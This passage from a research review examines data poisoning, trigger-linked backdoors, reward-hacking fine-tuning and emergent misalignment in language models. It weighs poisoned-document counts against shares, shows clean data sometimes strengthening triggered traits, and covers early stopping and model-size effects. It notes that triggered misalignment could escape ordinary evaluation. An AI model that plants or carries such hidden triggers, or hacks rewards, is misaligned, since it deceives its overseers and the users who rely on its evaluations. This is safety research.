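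A smaller set of runs bears more directly on whether larger models need more poisoned documents. The researchers fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained each model on a roughly compute-optimal amount of text, as Souly and colleagues had done. The table gives the final 32-answer success rates for the weaker trigger, with one seed per cell.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
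|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

At 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle model was the most affected, which neither the number of documents nor their share of the data explains alone. All three models should have had similar success rates if only the number mattered, and the smallest should have been the most affected if only the share mattered, because poison made up 0.07% of its text, compared with 0.025% and 0.01% for the others. This pattern could happen if size makes a model more susceptible while clean text weakens the backdoor, with the second effect becoming larger than the first somewhere between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

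The 1.7-billion-parameter model's 20.8% is far above the 4.0% average for models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents. The extra clean text may have greatly weakened the backdoor, but a lucky seed is at least as likely an explanation. The 4-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000, which the researchers attribute to noise.

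Every model scored zero with 250 documents, so we can't tell from these results which model is most susceptible. They don't contradict the gibberish result either, because that was for an easier behaviour. The documents in these runs were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much poisoned text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

### When clean data makes the poison work

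In the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* found cases in which the poison needed clean data to work. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers, some of which carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, although none contained any German words. The prompts for these poisoned examples all included a particular trigger name. The clean examples were similar lists without the name or the tendency. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training set also included 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question contained the name, and never otherwise.

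Adding clean data also makes training longer, which might have caused the effect instead. To check this, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and still got no German. Even 100,000 poisoned examples, trained for 7,820 steps with no clean data, gave at most 4.0%. They didn't repeat this control for the smaller mixtures, so the extra steps could explain part of the rise between the two ends of the curve. When they removed the trigger name from all the examples, the effect disappeared in each of nine set-ups, including some that had reached over 90%.

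The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect. The rate of German answers was 18% with 500 and 70% with 1,500, and increasing the number to 5,000 added almost nothing. With 500 poisoned examples, more clean data weakened the effect. Every run with 25,000 or 50,000 clean examples produced some German, with peak rates of 10% to 24%, but with 200,000 the peaks were only 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted even with 400,000 clean ones.

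Batch size also changed the minimum. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones had no effect at batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64, even though smaller batches meant more optimiser steps. At a batch size of 256, which put slightly more than one poisoned example in each batch on average, two of three runs reached 24%. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. Their backdoors needed fewer poisoned examples when each batch held only a few. Perhaps the signal in one number list is so weak that several lists must be in the same batch to have an effect, whereas a single document that openly switches to German is enough.

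### More poison, less effect

When the total number of examples is fixed, adding poisoned examples means removing clean ones, and the effect can rise and then fall as the poisoned share grows. With 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when none or all of them were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. In a second set of runs, 30% poison gave only 36.7% and the peak came at 35% poison, so the rise and fall is more reliable than the exact height or position of the peak.

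The researchers found the same pattern with misalignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some or all of which showed reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing it properly. The reward-hacking examples had a special system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), while the clean ones had an ordinary prompt. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the special prompt were misaligned. After training, the rate was 6.7% when all 970 examples showed reward hacking, but 15.7% when only 20% of them (about 194) did, with the same number of training steps. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4%.

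These rates are shares of all answers, each taken from the point in training when the rate was highest, so they are probably slightly too high. The increase is also much smaller than in the German experiment. But it shows that ranking doses by the number of harmful examples can give the wrong order for misalignment as well as for backdoors. A researcher who tested only the fully poisoned dataset would conclude that it was nearly harmless.

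The kind of clean data mattered as much as the amount. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the clean answers with general instructions lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone. In the German experiment, general instructions couldn't replace the clean number lists. The researchers also trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits, and poisoned 500 of the images with a visible mark and a wrong label. Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised the error rate on other marked digits from 9.8% to 60.5%, while adding clean images of different digits lowered it to 6.2%.

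Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, needed clean data over a narrower range of poisoned examples, from a few thousand to about 50,000, compared with about 500 to more than 100,000 for Qwen3-8B. Without clean data, Gemma never answered in German after training on 15,000 poisoned number lists. With 100,000, it answered the trigger in German 54% to 84% of the time, and with 200,000 it always did.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count, because the two models came from different developers and had different training settings. Qwen3-8B was trained at a learning rate of 0.0008 with a rank-16 adapter and a scale of 1, while Gemma-3-4b-it was trained at 0.0001 with a rank-8 adapter and a scale of 4. Each model also generated its own clean and poisoned lists, so the training data differed too.

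### Why contrast might matter

*Homeopathic Learning* proposes that this happens because poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each combines the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the trigger (the name), so the model can associate German with either. If it associates German with the task, the tendency toward German won't appear in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve continuing number lists. Clean examples contain the task without the tendency, so the trigger becomes the better explanation for it.

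A simple regression makes this precise. Let t be how strongly the model associates the trait with the task, and g how strongly it associates the trait with the trigger. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the model chooses t and g to minimise

$$n_p(1 - t - g)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The first term is smallest when the task and trigger together fully account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The second penalises associating the trait with the task, and grows with the amount of clean data. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing each association. A trigger is only a small part of a prompt, so using it requires a larger change to the model, and c is much larger than a. Solving for g gives the strength of the backdoor in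 ordinary conversation:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, g is 0.03, because the term c/a is 30 and makes up most of the denominator. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task shrinks that term to 0.015 and raises g to 0.76. More clean data can't raise g much further, because the term c/nₚ depends only on the number of poisoned examples. For the same reason, the formula also predicts a minimum number of poisoned examples.

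The formula fits the shape of the results better than the details. With a fixed total and perfectly matched clean data, it predicts a peak at about 50% poison, but in the experiments the peak was at 30% to 35%. Lowering q to about 0.25 would move the predicted peak to a third, but it isn't obvious why number lists that differ mainly in the name should match so poorly. The formula also predicts that poison alone can never produce a strong backdoor, which the Gemma results contradict. And it doesn't include batch size, so it can't explain why too much clean data eventually weakened the effect.

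Model size doesn't appear in the formula either, but it could affect a and c. If larger models needed less change to pick up on a small cue such as a name, c would be lower for them, and the same mixture would produce a stronger backdoor.

### Count, share or contrast

Which of these determines the dose probably depends on how the clean examples relate to the behaviour. If the poisoned examples display the behaviour openly and the clean ones have little to do with it, clean training interferes only slightly, and the number of poisoned examples is the best guide. The gibberish backdoor and the trained reply in Tan and colleagues' experiment both fit this description.

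The share of poisoned examples matters more when clean examples directly contradict them and nothing in the prompt tells the two apart. *Homeopathic Learning* cites an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues on a similar transfer of hidden traits, in which taking 25% of the data from an unbiased model was enough to stop the transfer almost completely. With a trigger, the same kind of clean data helps the model learn the poisoned behavior instead of preventing it, because the model can fit both sets of examples by behaving differently when the trigger is present. The contrast between the two sets then matters more than the number or share of poisoned examples, at least until those examples become too sparse.

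The standard insecure-code dataset has no trigger and no clean examples, so none of these experiments directly tests how dilution would change its effect. Mixing in secure answers to similar requests would probably weaken the misalignment, since the model would be trained toward both kinds of answer. If the insecure examples also had a distinctive prompt, the mixture could instead produce a model that is misaligned only when it sees that prompt, and ordinary evaluation questions would miss it. Model size could matter because larger models may detect subtler differences between prompts. The same mixture might then make a small model slightly misaligned everywhere and a large one strongly misaligned in a few contexts, so which model had the higher misalignment rate would depend on the prompts used in the evaluation.

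## How long should each model be trained?

After choosing the data and learning rate, a researcher has to decide when to stop training each model. Two models can count as equally trained if they have had the same number of examples, epochs or optimiser steps, or if they have made the same progress on the harmful task.

### Steps, epochs and batches

A simple formula links the first three:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

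Any leftover examples form a smaller final batch, so the result is rounded up. The table shows the formula's results for three experiments, each with one epoch of training on harmful data.

| Experiment | Examples | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | 6,000 | 8 | 750 |
| Askin and colleagues | 4,100 | 16 | 257 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 5,400 | 128 | 43 |

Fixing the number of steps instead makes the number of epochs vary across datasets. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on every dataset, with a batch size of 32. That is 16,000 examples, which would be 2.7 passes through the insecure-code data and 2.3 through the somewhat larger set of bad medical advice.

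The batch size stated in a paper can also be smaller than the number of examples used per step, because training programs often split a large batch into pieces that fit in memory. Rao and colleagues give a batch size of 2, but they equate five steps with 40 examples, which is 8 per step. Someone who used 2 as the full batch size would take four times as many steps per epoch.

Even a correct step count is little use without the learning rate. Askin and colleagues started at 0.0001 and lowered the rate steadily to zero, so their 257 steps could shift each trained parameter by about 0.013. The 750 steps of Drake and Eberstadt could shift each one by at most 0.0075, so the shorter run was probably the stronger one.

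These problems mostly disappear within a single size sweep. If every model gets the same dataset and batch size, equal epochs also mean equal examples and steps. Progress on the task can still differ, because models learn at different speeds. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports full fine-tuning of two models of similar size. Qwen-14B gave up to 36% misaligned answers after one epoch, while Gemma-3-12B needed three epochs to reach 10% on any dataset.

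### Twelve models with regular checkpoints

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked individual large models during training more closely than anyone else has. They trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with two seeds each. Every model had a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and alpha 64 on its attention and MLP matrices, and a matched control trained on secure code. They say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps they report are multiples of four.

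To measure misalignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and sampled three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. They then measured the gap between the control's average score and the insecure-code model's, and counted a model as misaligned if the gap was statistically significant. Their results therefore aren't the usual misalignment rates.

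They chose a learning rate for each model using "established scaling heuristics", but they don't name the rule or list the rates. One candidate is the formula in Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*:

$$\text{learning rate} = 0.00005 \times 10 \times \left(\frac{2000}{\text{width}}\right)^{p}$$

The factor of 10 applies only to LoRA, and p is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. The same guide suggests batch sizes like 128, which Schreiber and Goldstein used. However, according to the documentation for the software version, Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, the formula covers only Llama and Qwen, and other models produce an error. The formula therefore can't have supplied the learning rates for the four DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models, at least not in that form. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, became the most misaligned open model in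 the study.

If they did use this formula for the other eight, the learning rate fell much faster with model width for Llama than for Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B would get a rate of about 0.00029, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is twice as wide, about 0.00017. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B would get almost the same rate, 0.00049 and 0.00047, because the Qwen exponent is so small. At a constant 0.00047, 43 steps could shift each trained number by 0.02, more than Drake and Eberstadt's 750 steps could. A short run may therefore have been a strong induction.

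### Misalignment after most of the task

To find out when misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein tested the checkpoints on writing insecure code as well as on alignment. They scored the security of each model's code on held-out problems and defined

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}} - S_{\text{end}}} \times 100\%$$

where S is the security score, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code. Seven of the 23 runs with complete data ended with a significant alignment gap. For each of these, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint at which the gap was not yet significant, which they call the safe step.

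| Model | Seed | Safe step | Task progress at safe step | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 200 | 8 | 100% | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 2.29 |

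On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the safe step, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed only about 1,000 examples to learn nearly all of it. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned, and that stopping early would avoid it.

The order of events is fairly convincing, but the 93% figure is less reliable than it looks. Task progress compares each model with its own final score, so 100% means only that the code was already as insecure as it would be at the end of the run. A checkpoint can also count as safe because the measurement was too noisy to detect a gap. In its other run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished with a gap of 1.34 points that was not significant, although Qwen3-30B-Base's smaller gap of 1.00 was. The DeepSeek base model could therefore have been somewhat misaligned well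 before step 36.

Schreiber and Goldstein also checked whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it, by giving the early-stopped models hostile system prompts such as an instruction to be evil. With that instruction, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, closer to the 36% for its secure-code control than to the 74% for the fully trained model. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B reached 43% to 48% on the hostile prompts, near the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the control's 21% to 27%. Much of the change in Qwen3-235B had probably happened by the early stopping point, but ordinary prompts didn't reveal it.

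The results were less consistent for dishonesty, which the researchers measured with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In 13 runs, the model became significantly less truthful than its control. In 11 of these, the models had learned an average of 99% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. But in the other two, Llama-3.1-70B was last safe at step 12, before it had learned any of the task by this measure, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was last safe at step 3, when it had learned 6%. Early stopping couldn't have let these two models learn much of the task without becoming less truthful.

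### Medical advice works sooner

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and much earlier than with insecure code. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 for eleven models, after at most 512 examples, whereas the earliest with insecure code was step 8. The twelfth model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe checkpoint.

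They put the average progress at these medical safe steps at 38.6%, but this isn't comparable with the 93% for code because they calculated it from the fall in training loss instead of a test of the task. It ranged from 4.4% for Qwen3-30B-Base to 72.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The difference in steps is better evidence, but it also has an ordinary explanation. The alignment test includes sentences about human safety and harm, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice is partly repeating its training. Truthfulness again declined later. It fell in seven of the models, and the six with a safe checkpoint had made 88.1% of their progress in loss when they reached it.

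The medical runs show no obvious relation between size and timing. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.1 were both last safe at step 3, although DeepSeek-V3.1 is over 160 times as large. With this inducer, the choice between 20 and 43 steps would have less effect on which models become misaligned, though it could still affect how misaligned they get.

### A slower run on GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't apply early stopping to GPT-4o. They tried to imitate checkpoints by training on successive slices of the data, but small slices had no measurable effect and large ones trained the model past the point they were looking for. Instead, they trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

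A learning rate 33 times lower than the default was still enough to teach the task, which suggests that the default is far higher than insecure code requires. That fits the idea that misalignment comes from training beyond what the task needs. But this result comes from one reduced rate on one closed model, so it doesn't establish that lower rates are safer in general. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 runs, the lowest rate produced the most misalignment. Whether a lower rate helps seems to depend on where a model starts on its dose-response curve.

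### Training loss as a measure of progress

A model's score on a test of insecure coding can level off while the model is still learning from the data. Once nearly all of its code is insecure, the score has little room to rise, but the loss can keep falling as the model assigns higher probabilities to the exact training answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared final training loss with misalignment in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4, using inducers that ranged from insecure code to car-maintenance advice. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. This fits a gradual process better than one that begins only after learning has finished. Exceptions included Phi-4 on risky financial advice, where the loss dropped quickly and then stayed nearly level.

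Their learning-rate schedule experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice to test whether it matters how a model reaches a given loss. In some runs, the learning rate fell smoothly along a cosine curve, with or without restarts that raised it again. In others, it rose and fell in repeated cycles. The cosine runs lasted about 300 steps, including 5, 30 or 80 to warm up to the full rate.

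Zhang and colleagues checked each pair of runs for exceptions, in which the run with the lower loss was better aligned. The largest exception was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the standard set of 24 questions, but only about 2 points on a set of 320 questions about harmful topics. The exceptions shrank steadily with more questions, as we would expect if most of them were noise. On the larger set, the correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84.

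For a given model and dataset, the loss predicts misalignment better than the schedule does. But the experiment is a limited test of the schedule, because the cyclic runs with the same learning rate had almost identical loss curves and the cosine runs converged by the end. It also used only one model, so we can't tell from it whether a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model with the same loss would be equally misaligned. The relation also doesn't hold for every inducer. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code runs, misalignment peaked at an intermediate loss and then fell.

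### Does more training keep adding misalignment?

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that the log probability Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct gave to harmful answers rose during the first epoch of training and then levelled off. If misalignment comes from overtraining, several epochs should produce more of it than one. Betley and colleagues trained the model with five seeds and tested it on multiple-choice questions, such as whether a person who has had enough of their husband should talk to him or consider a hitman.

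Betley and colleagues wanted to know whether emergent misalignment resembles grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only after much more training. In the peer-review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee objected that their runs diverged at step 40, whereas grokking takes a few thousand steps. The team agreed that the two differ and replied that training for more epochs does not increase emergent misalignment. Removing weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights and matters for grokking, also made no difference.

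The timing in these runs also differs from Schreiber and Goldstein's account. According to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the secure and insecure models began to write different code before step 40 and began to differ in alignment after about step 40. The insecure model then kept improving at its task. Betley and colleagues concluded that the skill and the misalignment are closely intertwined, and doubted that early stopping would be a simple remedy.

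The step counts here are easy to misread. Forty steps is almost all of Schreiber and Goldstein's run, but Betley and colleagues' runs lasted at least 300 steps. If those runs covered the 6,000 examples in one epoch, each batch held at most 20 examples and the models diverged within the first 800. Measured in examples, this is slightly earlier than in any of Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs.

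Both groups found that the harmful skill appears before the broad misbehaviour. They disagree about how much of the skill the model has yet to learn by then, which depends partly on how each group measures it. The plateau is evidence against misalignment growing for as long as training continues, but misalignment could still grow during the rest of the first epoch, after the model has learned most of the task. "Overtrained" is also an odd description of a 43-step run, since Thinking Machines recommends at least 100 steps for fine-tuning and says 1,000 or more usually work best.

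The plateau may not hold for every model or set-up. Gemma-3-12B needed its second and third epochs to reach 10%. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that penalising a model during training for using certain internal features kept misalignment down for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 0.0000375 instead of one that fell from 0.000075 to zero, which keeps the total learning rate over the first epoch about the same. Extra epochs may matter most when a deliberate constraint slows the induction or the model is hard to misalign.

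### What a fixed stopping point does to a size sweep

If larger models learn the task sooner, a fixed number of steps gives them more training after they have learned it. Part of the correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found between size and misalignment could then reflect learning speed. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 and trained for another 35 steps.

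The larger Llama model learned more slowly than the smaller one. With the same seed, Llama-3.1-8B had learned the whole task by step 20, while Llama-3.1-70B had learned 87% of it by step 28 and 93% by step 32. A lower learning rate for the larger model might explain this, but the rates are unpublished. The number of steps after a model's safe step doesn't explain the final gaps very well. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had only seven such steps and still ended with a larger gap than Qwen3-235B, which had 19 in one run and 31 in the other.

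The stopping point still affects which models look susceptible. Seven runs ended up misaligned, and the next table shows which of them a researcher would have detected if they had stopped training earlier.

| Last step of training | Runs with a significant gap |
|---|---|
| 8 | None |
| 20 | Both of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of Qwen3-235B |
| 32 | The above, plus the other Qwen3-235B run and Llama-3.1-70B |
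| 43 | The above, plus Qwen3-30B-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |

The smallest misaligned model has 235 billion parameters at step 20 and 30 billion at step 43. Nobody knows whether any of the remaining models would have become misaligned by step 100, or whether their misalignment scores would have stayed level however long they trained. Small models take the least compute to train for longer, so a sweep could train each of them until both its loss and its misalignment stop changing, saving checkpoints along the way. A small model that stayed aligned throughout such a run would be much better evidence of a size effect than one that was still aligned after 43 steps.

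## Do larger models become more misaligned from the same narrow fine-tuning?

In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues report "very consistent results" that narrow fine-tuning causes stronger misalignment in larger and more capable models. They use this claim to help defend the name "emergent misalignment", because machine-learning researchers usually call an ability emergent when large models have it and small ones don't.

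### The evidence for a size effect

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, mainly OpenAI's, on insecure code. GPT-4.1 became more misaligned than either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect, and GPT-3.5 showed very little. Drake and Eberstadt put the reported misalignment rates at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

The supplement also cites results from open models. Turner and colleagues found that misalignment increased with size. Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. Taylor and colleagues found the same after training models on reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in Chua and colleagues' medical-advice runs, about 42% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter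 model.

Betley and colleagues also have a theory that predicts a size effect. They think the model infers a malicious intention behind the insecure code and then acts on that intention in other contexts. This takes fairly advanced reasoning, which they would be very surprised to find in a weak model.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the broadest statistical evidence, from GPT-4o and 12 open models. They measured the alignment gap, which is how far a model trained on insecure code scored below its secure-code control, out of 10. The gap's correlation with parameter count was 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounts for about 45% of the variation between models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, the correlation rose to 0.90.

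### Which models produce the correlation?

The insecure-code result depends heavily on the four models with 200 billion parameters or more. Among the other nine, the average gaps in Schreiber and Goldstein's results correlate with size at only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models. The same calculation on all 13 models gives 0.79 rather than the published 0.67, so they may have averaged the runs differently, but 0.3 is far below both figures. They acknowledge that the largest models could account for the result, and suggest there may be a threshold rather than a steady rise.

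Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences in architecture and training data. The table gives the average gap for each family with more than one size, keeping base models separate from those trained to follow instructions.

| Family | Average gap by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruct | 4B: 0.00, 30B: 0.27, 235B: 1.12 |
| Llama 3, base | 8B: 0.07, 70B: 1.53 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 8B: 0.20, 70B: −0.02 |
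| GPT-OSS | 20B: −0.97, 120B: 0.23 |

The gap in alignment between fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code grows with model size in Qwen3 and the Llama base models, but not in the Llama instruct models. Contrary to the overall trend, GPT-OSS-20B scored as better aligned after insecure code than after secure code, though the difference was not statistically significant in either of its two runs. The larger Llama instruct model had a small positive gap with one seed and a significant negative gap with the other, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two models means little.

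Models of the same size also differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671 billion parameters, but their average gaps were 3.74 and 1.82. Of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the base model had a gap of about 1.5 and the instruct model had none. The instruct model is also a later release, so instruction training is not the only difference between them.

Model size can also be counted in more than one way. The open models above 70 billion parameters all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein count the total, reasoning that all the parameters may influence what a model learns from fine-tuning. Counting only the parameters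 used for each token would have made the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models the largest open models in the study, and only one of them had a sizeable gap.

A model's architecture may also change the induction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* excludes mixture-of-experts models because a LoRA adapter on a set of experts isn't equivalent to one on an ordinary MLP. Schreiber and Goldstein's results therefore can't separate the effects of size and architecture above 70 billion parameters.

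The medical correlation is harder to dismiss because it is much stronger and doesn't depend on GPT-4o. But it includes the same very large mixture-of-experts models, and readers can't use Schreiber and Goldstein's tables to check how it changes without them, because the tables for the medical runs list safe stopping points rather than final gaps.

### Closed models of unknown size

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so Schreiber and Goldstein's figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is an estimate from outside the company. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o and better at many tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it is larger. Comparing the two models therefore gives better evidence about capability than about size.

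The comparisons with the mini models are more informative, since a mini model is presumably smaller than the full model of the same generation. But the training may not have been equally strong, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning settings, which could differ between models.

Results for the same closed model also vary between studies. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it the original eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 20% in Betley and colleagues' experiment. That difference is too small to explain the gap between GPT-4.1, at 50%, and GPT-4o-mini, at almost zero, but it makes smaller differences between models hard to interpret when they come from different studies.

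### The answer depends on the inducer

Drake and Eberstadt found that, among Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA, only the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers more than about 2% of the time. With full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 7-billion-parameter model was at least as misaligned as the 32-billion-parameter one. Averaged over three seeds, 24.2% of the smaller model's answers were misaligned, compared with 19.2% of the larger model's (22.1%, 18.1% and 17.3% for the individual seeds).

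A ceiling on the misalignment rate can't explain the similarity, because both models could go higher. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the medical training while steering the models' activations away from the misalignment persona direction, then removed the steering before testing. The misalignment rate had risen to about 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model, the opposite of what one might expect. The smaller model showed the larger increase.

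However, the difference between model sizes on insecure code was found with LoRA, while the similarity on medical advice was found with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on insecure code barely misaligned even the 32-billion-parameter model. After LoRA training on medical advice, 25.1% of that model's answers were misaligned, but Drake and Eberstadt don't report a matching run on the 7-billion-parameter model. The training method could therefore explain some of the difference between the inducers.

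The result still fits Betley and colleagues' explanation if the difficulty of inferring malicious intent depends on the training data. Inferring it from bad medical advice should be much easier than inferring it from code with an unmentioned security flaw, so a 7-billion-parameter model may be capable of the first but not the second. Betley and colleagues' broader statement that weaker models show "at most very small degrees" of emergent misalignment would then apply to insecure code but not to medical advice.

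The two inducers may also differ in how far they exceed the minimum share of bad examples needed to cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who mixed correct and incorrect examples in GPT-4o's training data. Insecure code caused emergent misalignment only when about 75% of the examples were bad, whereas about 25% was enough for health advice. A dataset of entirely bad medical advice may therefore be far above the minimum for both of Drake and Eberstadt's models, which would hide any difference between the two models' minimums.

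Some of the difference comes from the format of the training data, not its subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. The advice format produced more misalignment, and changing the format alone reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. Before any harmful training, they also measured how similar the model's internal representations of the test prompts were to those of the training prompts. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

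Li and colleagues used models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and did not set out to compare sizes, but their result suggests a reason the size effect could vary by inducer. The standard evaluation questions are mostly requests for opinions or advice, so they are closer to medical advice than to code. A small model might generalise bad behaviour to similar prompts as readily as a large one, but less readily to dissimilar prompts.

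Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of 0.90 on medical advice and Drake and Eberstadt's similar rates at 7 and 32 billion parameters can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The correlation covers models from 4 to 671 billion parameters, a 168-fold range, while Drake and Eberstadt's two models differ in size by a factor of less than five. Even the 4-billion-parameter model became misaligned, so the trend is in how misaligned the models became.

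### Experiments that find no trend

The main evidence against a general size effect comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. After giving all eight models the same training, the researchers tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each kind of misbehaviour, they calculated

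$$\text{shift} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the share of coherent answers that show the misbehaviour. (For some kinds, such as deception, they also exclude refusals.) A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that every counted answer shows it. The table gives each model's average shift over all the datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
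|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and shift is −0.12, close to zero. The two extreme models may not be good evidence about size. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its misbehaviour may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters didn't reach the part that passes information between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers. This may be why training hardly changed its behaviour.

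The researchers included two pairs of models specifically to compare sizes within a family. The Gemma 3 models had almost identical shifts, and Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher shift than Qwen3-32B. These shifts are calculated only from coherent answers, whose share fell by 26.5 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model and 12.9 for the larger one. If nearly all answers were coherent before training, a rough correction for the lost answers gives both models a shift of about 0.17. The order of the two Qwen models therefore depends on whether incoherent answers are counted, but neither calculation shows the larger model as clearly more misaligned.

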